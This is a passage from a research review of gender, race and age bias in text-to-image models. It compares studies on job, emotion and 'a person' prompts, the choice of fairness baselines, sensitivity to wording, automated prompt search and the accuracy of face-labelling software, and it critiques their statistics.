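| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
| Jobs | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | Installers 0%, construction 1% |

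Job prompts gave by far the most extreme results. Most produced almost only men, while the results for objects clustered around 40% women. Lyu and colleagues found the same difference on a much smaller scale.

Prompts about activities reveal gender differences that a list of jobs would miss. Women appeared in 68% of pictures of people doing laundry and 66% of pictures of people washing dishes, but only 5% of pictures of outdoor work on the home. The share of women was 24% for general activities involving money, such as worrying about it.

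People tend to associate the flute and violin with women and the drums with men. The models reproduced this stereotype, showing more women in pictures of flutes and violins than in pictures of drums. But women appeared in only about 27% of the pictures across all the musical instruments, because the models also had a general bias towards men that lowered the share of women for every instrument.

The results for occupations also suggest that the models both exaggerate existing majorities and add men. Girrbach and colleagues compared the generated images with US workforce figures for 365 occupations. In occupations where most workers are men, the share of men was higher in the images than in the workforce in 79% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. In occupations where most workers are women, the share of women was higher in the images in just over 60% of cases for the two FLUX models,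 53% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and just over 40% for the two Medium models. If a model only exaggerated existing majorities, both percentages would be near 100%, whereas if it only added men, the first would be near 100% and the second near zero. The actual figures fall between these two patterns.

The five models also ranked the prompts in a similar order. For jobs, the correlation between any two models' rankings was at least 0.87, where 1 would be an identical order. For objects, it was as low as 0.58. The agreement is less impressive than it would be among unrelated models, because the five models come from only two developers and the closest matches were mostly between models from the same developer.

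### Emotion words

In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding an emotion word to a prompt changes who appears in the picture as well as their expression. They compared "a photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing" with versions that added "happy", "sad", "angry", "surprised", "disgusted" or "fearful". They tested eight models, four from Western developers, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and four from Chinese developers, including Qwen-Image and Hunyuan-DiT. They generated 1,000 pictures per model and prompt, for a total of 56,000 faces.

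Negative emotions produced more men, more white people and older people:

- Without an emotion word, 80% of the people looked 20 to 39 years old and 8% looked 40 to 59. With "angry", those shares were 40% and 54%.
- "Disgusted" raised the share of white faces from 49% to 81% and cut the share of Asian faces from 26% to 2%.
- The share of men averaged about 58% without an emotion word and 74% with "sad".

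"Happy" changed the mix of people least.

Wei and colleagues checked whether the labelling software misclassified women as men when they looked angry. They generated faces from prompts that named both a gender and an emotion. For every emotion, the software's label matched the named gender at least 97% of the time, so this kind of error can't explain the shift towards men. Prompts with "fearful" often produced people with their hands over their faces. The team replaced these pictures, so the results for fear describe only people whose faces were visible.

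As with "threatening" in 2022, the models departed from human stereotypes. Psychologists have found that people associate anger and disgust more with men, and sadness and fear more with women, but the image models produced more men for all four. Wei and colleagues describe this as a coarser pattern, in which the gender shown varies with whether a feeling is good or bad but not with the finer distinctions people make. Surprise doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it can be pleasant or unpleasant, yet it produced 80% men, more than sadness or fear. The researchers suggest that the intensity of an emotion may matter too, but they didn't measure it.

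The Western and Chinese models gave similar results on average, but individual models within each group differed greatly. Without an emotion word in the prompt, Proteus produced 97% men and SANA produced 95% women, although both are Western. Averaging four models evens out their extremes, which accounts for part of the similarity between the groups. Four models per group are also too few to rule out a moderate difference.

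The prompts without an emotion word also show why it helps to count combinations of attributes. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew women in 17% of its pictures, Black people in 14% and people under 40 in 97%. If these attributes were independent, about 2.3% of the pictures would show Black women under 40, but only 0.6% did. Separate counts for gender and race would have missed most of this shortfall. SANA drew no Black people at all, so a count of race alone would have found the problem there.

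### Whether newer models are more even

The study with the most models offers little evidence on whether these skews are shrinking, because it measures bias in which objects appear in the pictures. In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They prompted each model for three pictures of each of 100 random objects. Their scores measure whether the requested object appeared, whether other objects appeared as well, and how evenly those extra objects were spread, so a tree behind a requested apple counts as a kind of bias.

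On a combination of these scores, general-purpose models improved over time and models for art and animation got worse. The scores give some indication of how closely models follow a prompt. They don't measure the gender, race or age of the people in the pictures, so they can't show that demographic skews are falling.

*Newer Is Not Fairer*, from September 2026, compares four generations of a single model family, Stable Diffusion, across 20 jobs. The study classed half of the jobs as historically male and half as historically female. Each model generated 20 pictures for each of five prompts per job, such as "a headshot of a" and "a person working as a", for a total of 8,000 pictures.

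| Model | Men in all pictures | Average distance from an even split, in points | Women compared with the US workforce, average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | −27.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | −27.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 32.5 | −31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | −20.4 |

Stable Diffusion XL was the most skewed on every measure, so the models did not improve steadily. The newest model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, produced fewer men overall than the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and came closer to the gender balance of the real workforce, but its results for each job were on average just as far from an even split. Its share of men among teachers was 45%, compared with about 80% in the three older models. Among pilots it was 98%, compared with 80% to 88% in the older models, which was further from an even split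 but close to the real workforce.

The newest of these four models dates from 2024, so the results don't cover models from 2025 or 2026. The study also compares them with GPT-image-1, a later model from OpenAI, but it used only 100 pictures, with one prompt for each of five jobs and 20 pictures per prompt. Men made up 70% of those pictures, compared with 84% for the same jobs in the four older models. The difference was fairly clear for programmers (80% men, compared with at least 97% in the older models), but there was no clear difference for nurses.

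The study also measures how much a prompt's wording affects the share of men in the images. Its prompt sensitivity index is the standard deviation of that share across the five prompts for a job. The average index rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and the study concludes that newer models are more sensitive to wording.

Much of the index may be due to chance. Even if wording has no effect, the share of men in sets of 20 pictures varies with a standard deviation of about 11 points for a job with 50% men and about 3 points for a job with 98% men. Given the overall shares of men, and treating the pictures as independent, chance alone could produce an average index of up to about 9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 10 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Chance also affects the finding that wording matters more for historically female jobs, since their shares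 of men were closer to 50%. Wording may well matter, but 20 pictures per prompt are too few to measure how much.

There is also reason to doubt the reported percentages. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that 42% of the nurses generated by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were men. Girrbach and colleagues tested five models, including this one, and found an average of 96% women for nursing jobs. Even if the other four models produced only women, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium could have produced at most about 20% men.

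Two differences between the studies could explain this. Girrbach and colleagues generated their pictures at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while *Newer Is Not Fairer* used 512 by 512 for all four models, and a lower resolution may alter or degrade the faces. The second difference is the labelling software, DeepFace, which matched the gender named in the prompt for only 81% of generated faces in a test by Wei and colleagues. The same two factors might explain why *Newer Is Not Fairer* disagrees with Vandewiele and colleagues about nurses from Stable Diffusion XL. The results for programmers and construction workers, with at least 97% men in every model generation, are much more reliable than those for nurses.

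### An even split, the workforce or a better society

The share of men or women in a set of pictures is evidence of bias only when compared with a baseline. Kay and colleagues used the real workforce as their baseline, while Cho and colleagues used an even split. Others would prefer pictures of a fairer society than the present one.

The argument for using the workforce as the benchmark is that pictures of a job should not mislead people about who does it. With an even split, half of the construction workers in generated images would be women, compared with 4% in the US workforce figures that *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses. The main objection is that past exclusion partly shaped the workforce. If 22% of surgeons are women, a generator that shows 22% would pass the test and continue to show surgery as a job for men.

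An even split avoids this objection and needs no statistics, so it is the default for many activities and objects, for which Girrbach and colleagues had no comparison figures. It works less well for race, because each group's expected share depends on the number of categories. Each group would get 25% of the pictures if there were four groups but 20% if there were five, even though the people are the same. For gender, an even split closely matches the general population, so the two standards are easy to confuse.

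Bianchi and colleagues come closest to the third view. They worry that depicting existing hierarchies will make it harder to imagine a world without them. This is a reason to show a higher proportion of women among surgeons than there is now, but it doesn't settle what the proportion should be. People who want a fairer society may disagree about whether it would have equal numbers of men and women in nursing, or only equal freedom to choose it. The third view also suits some uses better than others. A careers leaflet can reasonably show the workforce its publisher hopes for, while a news report about today's nurses has more reason to show the present one.

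The pictures of teachers from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium show how much the choice of standard can matter. Women made up 55% of the 100 pictures, which is within the margin of error of an even split. But women are 74% of the US workforce in the category that the study used, so by that standard the model shows 19 points too few. Someone who wants more men to become teachers might prefer the model's mix to the real one.

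The two standards point in opposite directions only when the model's share lies between 50% and the workforce share, as it does here. Many results lie outside that range. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, for instance, 22% of social workers were women, compared with 82% in the workforce, which is too few by either standard. A model that shows every nurse as a woman has too many by both. The choice of standard therefore matters less for the most extreme findings than for models that have moved part of the way towards balance.

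### Matching a prompt to a statistic

Anyone using the workforce standard also has to decide which workers a prompt refers to. US statistics have no single category for "cleaner". About 29% of janitors and building cleaners are women, compared with 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses a weighted average of 46%. The four models drew women in 8% to 20% of their pictures of cleaners, which is 26 to 38 percentage points below that average, 9 to 21 below the figure for janitors, and 69 to 81 below the figure for housekeepers.

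As noted in the study, the gap runs in the same direction in each case. But the choice of category can make the gap several times larger or smaller, so an average over 20 jobs depends on these choices. The grammar of the prompt may also matter. Bianchi and colleagues, also using Stable Diffusion, got only female-looking faces for "a person cleaning".

Choosing a comparison group for "scientist" is even harder, because the size of the gap depends on which scientists are counted. The study uses a broad US category in which 48% of workers are women. Within that category, women are about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. The models drew between 1% and 18% women. The top of that range is far below the figure for the broad category but close to the figure for physicists. If a model usually draws a physicist when prompted for a scientist, part of the apparent gender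 gap comes from the narrow range of fields it depicts. Researchers could test this by looking at the equipment in the pictures or by naming the field in the prompt.

The same question applies to "teacher". The 74% comes from a category for schoolteachers. A figure for university teachers alone would be lower, which would narrow the 19-point gap.

Most of these studies use US statistics even though people use the models all over the world. Bianchi and colleagues justify this by noting that the basic training dataset was built in the United States and that models tend to reflect American norms. In their tests, 96% of Stable Diffusion's kitchens and 99% of its front doors looked more like those it generated for North America than those it generated for Asia or Africa. This is a good reason to expect American patterns in the pictures, but a weaker reason to judge them by American figures, since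 a user elsewhere may want a picture of a local nurse or kitchen. *BAFIS* (2026), which tests prompts in English and German, uses German employment figures for 2024 instead.

For race, whether a model looks biased can depend on the population it is compared with. Wei and colleagues first compared the generated faces with the world population. No global statistics on race exist, so for most countries they assigned the whole population to one racial group, which put white people at about 11% of the world. By that standard, most of the models drew far too many white faces. Some of the Western models, including FLUX, came closer to the populations of the United States and Europe. Hunyuan-DiT drew about 90% Asian faces, which is far too many for the world but close to the population of China, where about 91% of people are Han Chinese. For age, all eight models drew too many people aged 20 to 39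 and too few older people with every reference population the researchers tried.

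## Experiments with "a person", and the effect of changing the wording

The prompt "a person" gives almost no hint about who to draw, unlike prompts about jobs, traits and emotions, so it should bring out a model's most general default. Balestri tried this prompt and three near-synonyms on two commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (also known as Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in late January 2026. Each model generated 400 pictures per prompt with its default settings, for a total of 3,200. The labelling software DeepFace then estimated each person's gender, race and age.

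Gemini drew women in 93.7% of its pictures, while GPT drew men in 70.6%. The table gives the results by wording.

| Wording | Men, GPT | Men, Gemini | Average age, GPT | Average age, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% | 33.7 | 24.1 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% | 32.9 | 25.3 |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 28.5 |
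| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% | 31.7 | 26.5 |

GPT's results range from almost all men to nearly three-quarters women, depending on the wording. This is a difference of 72 percentage points, and with 400 pictures per wording, chance could explain only about 7.

Balestri concludes that the same words affect the two models differently. But the four wordings come in the same order in both columns for men, with "a human being" at the top and "someone" at the bottom. Two unrelated orderings of four items would match one time in 24, so this could be luck. It would also fit the simpler explanation that the words have similar associations in both models and each model adds its own general skew. Average age doesn't follow this pattern, since it fell from the first wording to the last in GPT and rose in Gemini.

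Race hardly varied. DeepFace labelled 96.4% of the people as white, and the share was almost the same for both models. It labelled 38 of GPT's people as Black and six as Asian, but none of Gemini's 1,600 people as either. Balestri reports that this pattern held for all four wordings. A separate measurement of skin tone found more variety in Gemini's pictures than the race labels suggest. Children and old people were rare in both models' pictures.

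Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier male bias, and that GPT may stay closer to its uncurated training data. The pictures can't confirm either idea, because software that rewrites the prompt before it reaches the model could produce the same results.

### What "the model's default" means

If a synonym can reverse the result, it isn't clear what GPT's default for gender is. One option is to speak only of the default for a given wording. Another is to average over the wordings that people use:

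average share of men = Σ wᵢ × P(man | wording i),

where wᵢ is the share of users who choose wording i. Balestri's figure of 70.6% gives each wording a weight of a quarter, which is a convenient choice but an arbitrary one. Suppose that users only ever wrote "a person" or "someone". GPT's pictures would then show equal numbers of men and women if 38% of those users chose "someone", and mostly women if more of them did. Researchers outside the company don't know the real weights.

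How the four wordings are weighted matters much less for Gemini, because any mix of them gives at least 86% women. It is therefore reasonable to say that Gemini had a female default for an unspecified person in January 2026. GPT's default depended on the wording. It was strongly male for "a human being" and "an individual", less strongly male for "a person", and female for "someone".

### Comparing pictures instead of counting labels

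In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan measured which group's pictures most resemble those for "a person", which avoided the need to label people. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old model, to generate 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts. The basic prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person", and the others named a gender, a continent, one of 27 countries, or a combination. To compare two prompts, they averaged the CLIP similarity over all 2,500 pairs made of one picture from each prompt. The Text-to-Image Association Test uses the same similarity measure.

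The pictures of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.64 to those of a man, 0.59 to those of a woman and 0.41 to those of a person of nonbinary gender. By country, the similarity was highest for the United States (0.77) and lowest for Papua New Guinea (0.31). The pictures of "a person from Oceania" were also much more similar to those of Australians than to those of Papua New Guineans. Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that the model's default person is a light-skinned Western man.

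The evidence for "light-skinned" and "Western" is much stronger than the evidence for "man". The differences between countries are large, and the sample pictures show them plainly. The gap between man and woman is only 0.05, and a gap in similarity is not a share of men. Suppose that a share p of the pictures of "a person" show men, and that these people look like the ones in the pictures for "a man" and "a woman". Write s(m,m) for the average similarity between two pictures of men, s(w,w) for two pictures of women, and s(m,w) for one of each. Then

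similarity to "a man" = p × s(m,m) + (1 − p) × s(m,w)

similarity to "a woman" = p × s(m,w) + (1 − p) × s(w,w).

With an even split, p is 0.5 and the difference between the two lines is [s(m,m) − s(w,w)]/2. So if pictures of men are 0.10 more similar to each other than pictures of women are, a model with an even split will show a gap of 0.05 in favour of men. Ghosh and Caliskan also compared pairs of pictures by eye, and their judgements agreed well with CLIP, but judging by eye has the same problem. They found that pictures of some groups were more varied than pictures of others, at least between countries.

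Ghosh and Caliskan had not planned to look for sexualised images, but Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaced some of the pictures of women with black squares, so they ran software that scores how sexually suggestive a picture is, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.77 for "a woman from Venezuela", 0.73 for Colombia and 0.62 for Mexico, compared with 0.32 for the United States and 0.16 for the United Kingdom. None of the prompts mentioned clothing or pose. The paper's title refers to women of colour in general, but the scores mainly support a claim about Latin American women. The averages for India (0.39) and Egypt (0.28) were close to the United States average, and those for Ethiopia and Japan were below the United Kingdom's.

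### Whose car is "a car"?

*When Cars Have Stereotypes* applies similar reasoning to images without people. If adding "for men" to the prompt barely changes the cars that a model generates, then its default cars were presumably already close to those it associates with men.

A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, recorded eight attributes of each object, such as its colour and the presence of text. For each attribute, a score compares the mix of values for the plain prompt with that for a named group. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For example, GPT Image-1 drew only sedans for the plain prompt and only hatchbacks "for young adults", so the score for body type is 1. The final score is the average over all eight attributes.

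Across five models and eight objects, images from the plain prompt were closest to those for middle-aged people (a distance of 0.222) and white people (0.234). They were farthest from those for elderly people (0.302), women (0.295) and Latinx people (0.291). Naming a group changed the object significantly, at the 1% level, in 269 of 360 combinations of model, object and group.

The audit calls the middle-aged, white default "remarkably robust", but the correlation it reports for this is only 0.37. In Qwen-Image, the plain objects were slightly closer to the versions for Asian people than to those for white people. FLUX.2 Pro's plain clocks were very close to its clocks for white people (0.160) and far from those for middle-aged people (0.448).

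I also doubt that the audit can always take a small distance to mean that the named group is the model's default. The phrase "for White people" may have little effect on a picture because captions rarely contain it, whatever the model's default is. Some large distances have little to do with design. GPT Image-1 printed "Black is Beautiful" on cups for Black people, and Qwen-Image decorated objects with faces from the named group. Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro responded to "cup for women" with menstrual cups. A control prompt such as "a car for people" would show how much any added phrase changes the picture.

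The audit tested other phrasings on some of the most skewed cases. Replacing "for" with "designed for" reduced the differences between groups by about 11%, and "targeted at" reduced them by less than 1%. Some reduction was likely even with the same wording, because the researchers had picked extreme cases. A few associations were very stable across models. For example, FLUX.2 Pro made all 20 of its laptops for women rose gold, and so did Nano Banana 2, which the researchers tested later.

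### Adding one word to a job

The hospital study by Vandewiele and colleagues varied the wording of its prompts. Besides "a portrait of a surgeon", it used "a corporate portrait", "a beautiful portrait", "an aesthetic portrait" and "a neutral portrait". Combining the five wordings with six models and five jobs gave 150 combinations, each with 100 pictures. The table shows the percentage of men for some of these combinations.

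| Model and job | No adjective | Neutral | Aesthetic | Corporate | Beautiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, surgeon | 17 | 17 | 7 | 67 | 5 |
| FLUX.1-dev, cardiologist | 90 | 79 | 58 | 96 | 43 |
| HiDream-I1-dev, hospital director | 72 | 46 | 57 | 25 | 15 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, hospital director | 99 | 95 | 90 | 93 | 50 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, paramedic | 82 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 20 |
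| Qwen-Image, surgeon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All six models, nurse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nurses are the most stable result in this literature. All 3,000 of them were women, with every adjective and in every model.

Adding "beautiful" to the prompt without an adjective lowered the share of men in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and job, excluding nurses. The other six stayed at 100% men.

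Vandewiele and colleagues also write that "corporate" favours men, but their counts don't support this as a general rule. Compared with no adjective, "corporate" raised the share of men in seven combinations, lowered it in ten and left it unchanged in seven. In FLUX.1-dev, it raised the share of men for all four jobs, but in HiDream-I1-dev it cut the share of men among hospital directors from 72% to 25%.

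These changes differ from the ones Balestri found. "Someone" and "a person" mean nearly the same thing, so a large difference between their results is hard to justify. "Beautiful" adds information, and people probably use it more often for portraits of women. Its result therefore shows an association with that word, much like the emotion words that Wei and colleagues tested, rather than an unstable response to "surgeon". "Neutral" is harder to classify because it seems to add nothing about the person, yet it lowered the share of men in HiDream's images of directors by 26 percentage points.

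### Searching for prompts that skew a model

Researchers can only try so many wordings by hand. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, had a computer look for them. A language model writes a prompt piece by piece, with instructions not to reveal the person's gender or race. At each step, the program generates pictures from several possible continuations and keeps those with the highest score:

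score = log P(prompt) + λ × log(average probability that the pictures show the target group).

The first term is high for natural text that follows the instructions. The second comes from small classifiers applied to the image model's internal activity. Raising λ puts more weight on skewing the pictures and less on natural wording.

The search added details to the prompts, such as a facial expression or an activity. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts for an artist produced 58% men. Adding "focusing intently" raised that share to 79%, while with "ethereally beautiful", 84% of the artists were women.

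The table shows the average results for that model and for a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce bias. Each search aimed at either men or women, with λ set to 100.

| Source of the prompts | Men, original | Men, debiased | Women, original | Women, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of jobs in a fixed template | 53% | 49% | 47% | 51% |
| Language model, no target | 69% | 59% | 27% | 36% |
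| Language model told to favour the target subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% | 41% |
| Automated search for the target | 91% | 76% | 66% | 42% |

The debiased model drew almost equal numbers of men and women on the fixed template, which resembles the prompts used to debias it. On prompts written by a language model, it drew 59% men, even without a search. Part of that change comes from the language model's choice of jobs, but a balanced result on one template doesn't guarantee the same on others.

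The search was less successful in the other direction, raising the share of women in the debiased model only from 36% to 42%. For race, it did not raise the share of white people in that model above what the language model achieved alone.

Another experiment fixed the job and varied only the description. For each of six jobs, including nurse and engineer, the search found descriptions that gave at least 61% men and others that gave at least 64% women. So in this model, the details in a prompt could outweigh the stereotype of the job.

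Some of these descriptions were not neutral. Plitsis and colleagues removed prompts that gave away the gender, which made up 16% to 17% of the prompts for the original model at this setting. But their published examples include an engineer in "a red dress" and a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being". A model that draws a woman for those prompts is following them. The search is also designed to find the worst cases, so its percentages don't measure how often ordinary prompts have the same effect.

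### Moving the person somewhere else

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' usual picture of a job stays the same when the prompt changes the context, such as by putting a nurse in a supermarket. It used 18 prompts for each of 92 jobs. Some named only the job, some added a fitting place or activity, and some added an unrelated one. Four downloadable models, including FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, each generated ten pictures per prompt, or 66,240 in all, and a vision-language model labelled them.

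The gender split barely changed for the jobs the paper presents in detail. Women made up 99% of the nurses and 98% to 100% of the dancers, depending on the model. Men made up 97% to 100% of the carpenters and 94% to 100% of the mechanics. Adding a related or unrelated setting moved these shares by at most 8 percentage points in any model. For nurses, this agrees with the hospital study, which used different wordings and labelled the pictures by hand.

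Kolli and colleagues picked these jobs to illustrate associations that persist, so these examples don't show how many of the 92 jobs behave this way. The paper also reports that 93.3% of all pairs of a job and a label were stable when the wording changed, but this figure is less informative than it looks. The average label, which could be any garment or object, appeared in only 1.2% of the pictures. A label that rare will usually be missing from all ten pictures for a prompt, leaving too few appearances for a statistical test to detect a change. Labels for camera framing and viewpoint appeared in 23.5% of the pictures on average, and only 65% of those pairs were stable.

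The paper also reports that unrelated settings make the pictures more uniform. Its measure is 0 if a model uses all possible labels equally often and 1 if it uses only one. Across all jobs combined, the average rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 with an unrelated one. But when the researchers calculated it for each job separately, it fell slightly, from 0.724 to 0.694. For example, a supermarket setting can make welders and lawyers look more like each other while making the pictures of welders a little more varied. So the increase doesn't mean that unexpected settings strengthen stereotypes of individual jobs.

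### Treating wordings as a sample

Choosing a few wordings adds sampling error, just as generating a limited number of pictures does. With m wordings and n pictures per wording, the standard error of the average share is roughly

√[σ²/m + v/(m × n)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the true shares between wordings, and v is the average of p(1 − p) within a wording.

For GPT Image 1.5, the share of men varied across the four wordings with a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points. This gives the 70.6% figure a standard error of about 16 points, of which the randomness of the 1,600 pictures contributes less than 1 point. A 95% interval that allows for having only four wordings would run from about 19% to 100% men. Spreading 1,600 pictures over 40 wordings would reduce the standard error to about 5 points, if the other wordings varied as much as these four. For Gemini, the corresponding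 interval runs from 0% to about 17% men, so four wordings were enough to establish its female default.

This calculation treats the wordings as random draws, but researchers pick them by hand. They should at least state what the wordings are meant to represent, such as near-synonyms, prompts that real users typed, or one job in many settings. An average over near-synonyms may not apply to the long, detailed prompts that the automated search produced.

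Studies should also report the result for each wording, or at least the lowest and highest. If a model drew men half the time regardless of wording, the gap between the lowest and highest of five wordings, with 100 pictures each, would still average about 12 points by chance. The 57-point spread for HiDream's hospital directors is far larger, but a 10-point spread would not be worth explaining.

Claims about a stable association should cover only results that keep the same direction across the wordings. "These models draw nurses as women" easily meets this standard. FLUX.1-dev drew 67% men when asked for a corporate portrait of a surgeon, so a claim that it draws surgeons as women has to specify the wording.

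Sensitivity to wording also affects individual users, however, so it is more than error to average away. A user who needs five pictures for a leaflet and writes "an individual" will probably get five men from GPT Image 1.5, whatever the average over other wordings, and has no reason to expect a different result from "someone". A skew that changes direction between synonyms is harder to anticipate and correct for than a known one. I think this makes Balestri's table more useful than either headline percentage. The table supports a claim about how GPT responds to particular words, and four words are enough to show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

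Low sensitivity to wording isn't a sign of fairness either. Qwen-Image responded least to the adjectives in the hospital study, and it drew every surgeon and every hospital director as a man.

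## How accurately the people in generated images can be labelled

Balestri's percentages for GPT and Gemini come from software that labelled 3,200 faces, while Vandewiele and colleagues sorted 15,000 pictures by eye. Nobody can sort millions of pictures by eye, so large studies depend on software, and the software's mistakes can change a count as much as rewording the prompt can. Lyu and colleagues measured those mistakes by running seven detectors on the 6,000 pictures that people had labelled for them.

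The two labellers worked independently and then discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They could not judge gender in 12.48% of the pictures. The share was 7% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 12% for Dreamlike Photoreal and 18% for Stable Diffusion XL.

### Seven detectors compared with people

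Three of the detectors use CLIP. The plain version compares each picture with the texts "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and picks the closer one. CLIP-Prob drops pictures without a detectable face, then those where CLIP is less than 90% confident. CLIP-Uncertain drops pictures that look more like an object than a person and adds a third text for uncertain gender. BLIP-2 answers a written question about the picture. Face++ is a commercial service, and MiVOLO and FairFace are classifiers built to estimate traits such as gender and age.

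The last column of the table shows how far each detector's bias score for Dreamlike was from the score based on human labels. The bottom row is for a detector that Lyu and colleagues built afterwards.

| Detector | Clear pictures kept | Unclear pictures removed | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | Error in Dreamlike's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% | −4.9% |
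| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% | +27.0% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% | +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 98.8% | 88.3% | +4.9% |
| Face++ | 97.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 77.1% | −5.9% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 81.4% | −2.9% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% | −5.6% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 97.5% | 82.9% | 99.0% | 92.4% | −0.5% |

CLIP-Prob had the highest overall accuracy, 98.2%, and the least accurate bias scores. The accuracy figure covers only the clear pictures a detector kept. CLIP-Prob kept about 1,000 of 5,250, so it correctly labelled only 19% of all the clear pictures.

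The CLIP-Prob filter raised Dreamlike's score from 0.63 to 0.80, an overestimate of 26.95%. Much of the rise was probably due to the small samples the filter left. Based on the published results for each prompt, randomly choosing three clear pictures per prompt would have raised the score to about 0.74, which is roughly two-thirds of the rise.

The rest may come from which pictures CLIP-Prob kept. A 90% cut-off keeps only the people CLIP labels male or female with high confidence. If a prompt produced ten men with beards and ten women with short hair and work clothes, the filter might keep most of the men and few of the women, so the prompt would appear to produce mostly men. For another prompt, the filter might remove most of the men instead.

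The published accuracy figures imply that about 72% of the pictures CLIP-Prob kept showed men, the same as among all the clear pictures, so the losses roughly cancelled out across all prompts. But the bias score ignores direction, so it rises whether a prompt loses pictures of men or of women. Lyu and colleagues do not report which pictures the filter removed, so this part of the explanation is likely but untested.

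A detector's score can also be accurate for a whole model but wrong for individual prompts. MiVOLO came within 3% of the human score for all three models, yet its scores for individual Dreamlike prompts were off by an average of 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1. A study that reports which professions are biased needs a detector that is accurate for each prompt.

CLIP-Enhance, the improved detector, first uses a face detector to remove pictures without a clear face. A second program removes pictures where another person is more than half as large as the main one, and crops the rest to the main person. CLIP then labels the gender. CLIP-Enhance's bias scores differed from the human ones by 0.47% to 1.23%, and its average error for a single prompt was 0.05 to 0.07. Lyu and colleagues tested it on the same 6,000 pictures whose problems had inspired the design, so its errors on new pictures may well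 be larger.

### Errors that affect one group more

All eight detectors were more accurate for men than for women. Uneven errors of this kind shift a count in a predictable direction. If p is the true share of men, a the accuracy for men and b the accuracy for women, then

measured share of men = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

With FairFace's accuracy, a model that drew only women would appear to draw 12% men, and a model with an even split would appear to draw 55%. Researchers who know a and b can reverse the calculation:

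p = [measured share − (1 − b)] / (a + b − 1).

Adjusting a count for a detector's error rates works only if those rates apply to the pictures being counted. A detector that recognises most women in portraits may do worse with women in helmets or surgical masks.

Other traits have the same problem. Wei and colleagues also tested software that rates attractiveness, and it was wrong for 23% of female faces and 9% of male ones.

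One common check, which Wei and colleagues used for their emotion words, is to name a group in the prompt and see whether the software assigns the generated person to that group. But a prompt for "a woman" tends to produce someone who is easy to recognise as a woman. An open prompt may produce more people who are hard to label, so this check probably underestimates the software's error rate on images from open prompts.

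### What a check of 50 pictures can exclude

*Newer Is Not Fairer* used DeepFace with its face-detection requirement switched off. DeepFace normally reports an error if it finds no face, but with the requirement off, it treats the whole picture as a face and labels it anyway. The paper states that faces were detected in all 8,100 pictures, but getting a label for every picture does not show this when the requirement is off. The paper tested Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, among other models, and people could not label many of the pictures that Lyu and colleagues generated with those two.

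One of the researchers checked 50 random pictures by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. The 95% interval for the true rate of agreement runs from about 86% to 99%, so an overall error rate much above 14% is unlikely. Even if 14% of the labels were wrong and every error was a woman labelled as a man, the share of men across all the pictures would fall from 76% to 62%, which is still a majority.

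The check provides very little evidence about accuracy for particular jobs. There were 20 jobs, so a random sample of 50 would include two or three nurses. If DeepFace mislabelled 40% of the nurses and made no other mistakes, only 2% of all labels would be wrong, and the check would find one error on average, fewer than the two it found.

Human labels strengthen the earlier doubts about the nurses. Lyu and colleagues found one man in 20 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and none in 20 from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports 40% and 42% men. Twenty pictures are enough to rule out a true share near 40% for Lyu and colleagues' prompt, though different wording and resolution may explain part of the gap.

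The same doubt applies to the paper's claim that 57.6% of the pictures for historically female jobs show men. If DeepFace often mistakes women for men, most of its errors will be in the jobs where the image model draws the most women. Checking 50 pictures of nurses that DeepFace had labelled male would have been far more informative than checking 50 pictures at random.

### Race labels

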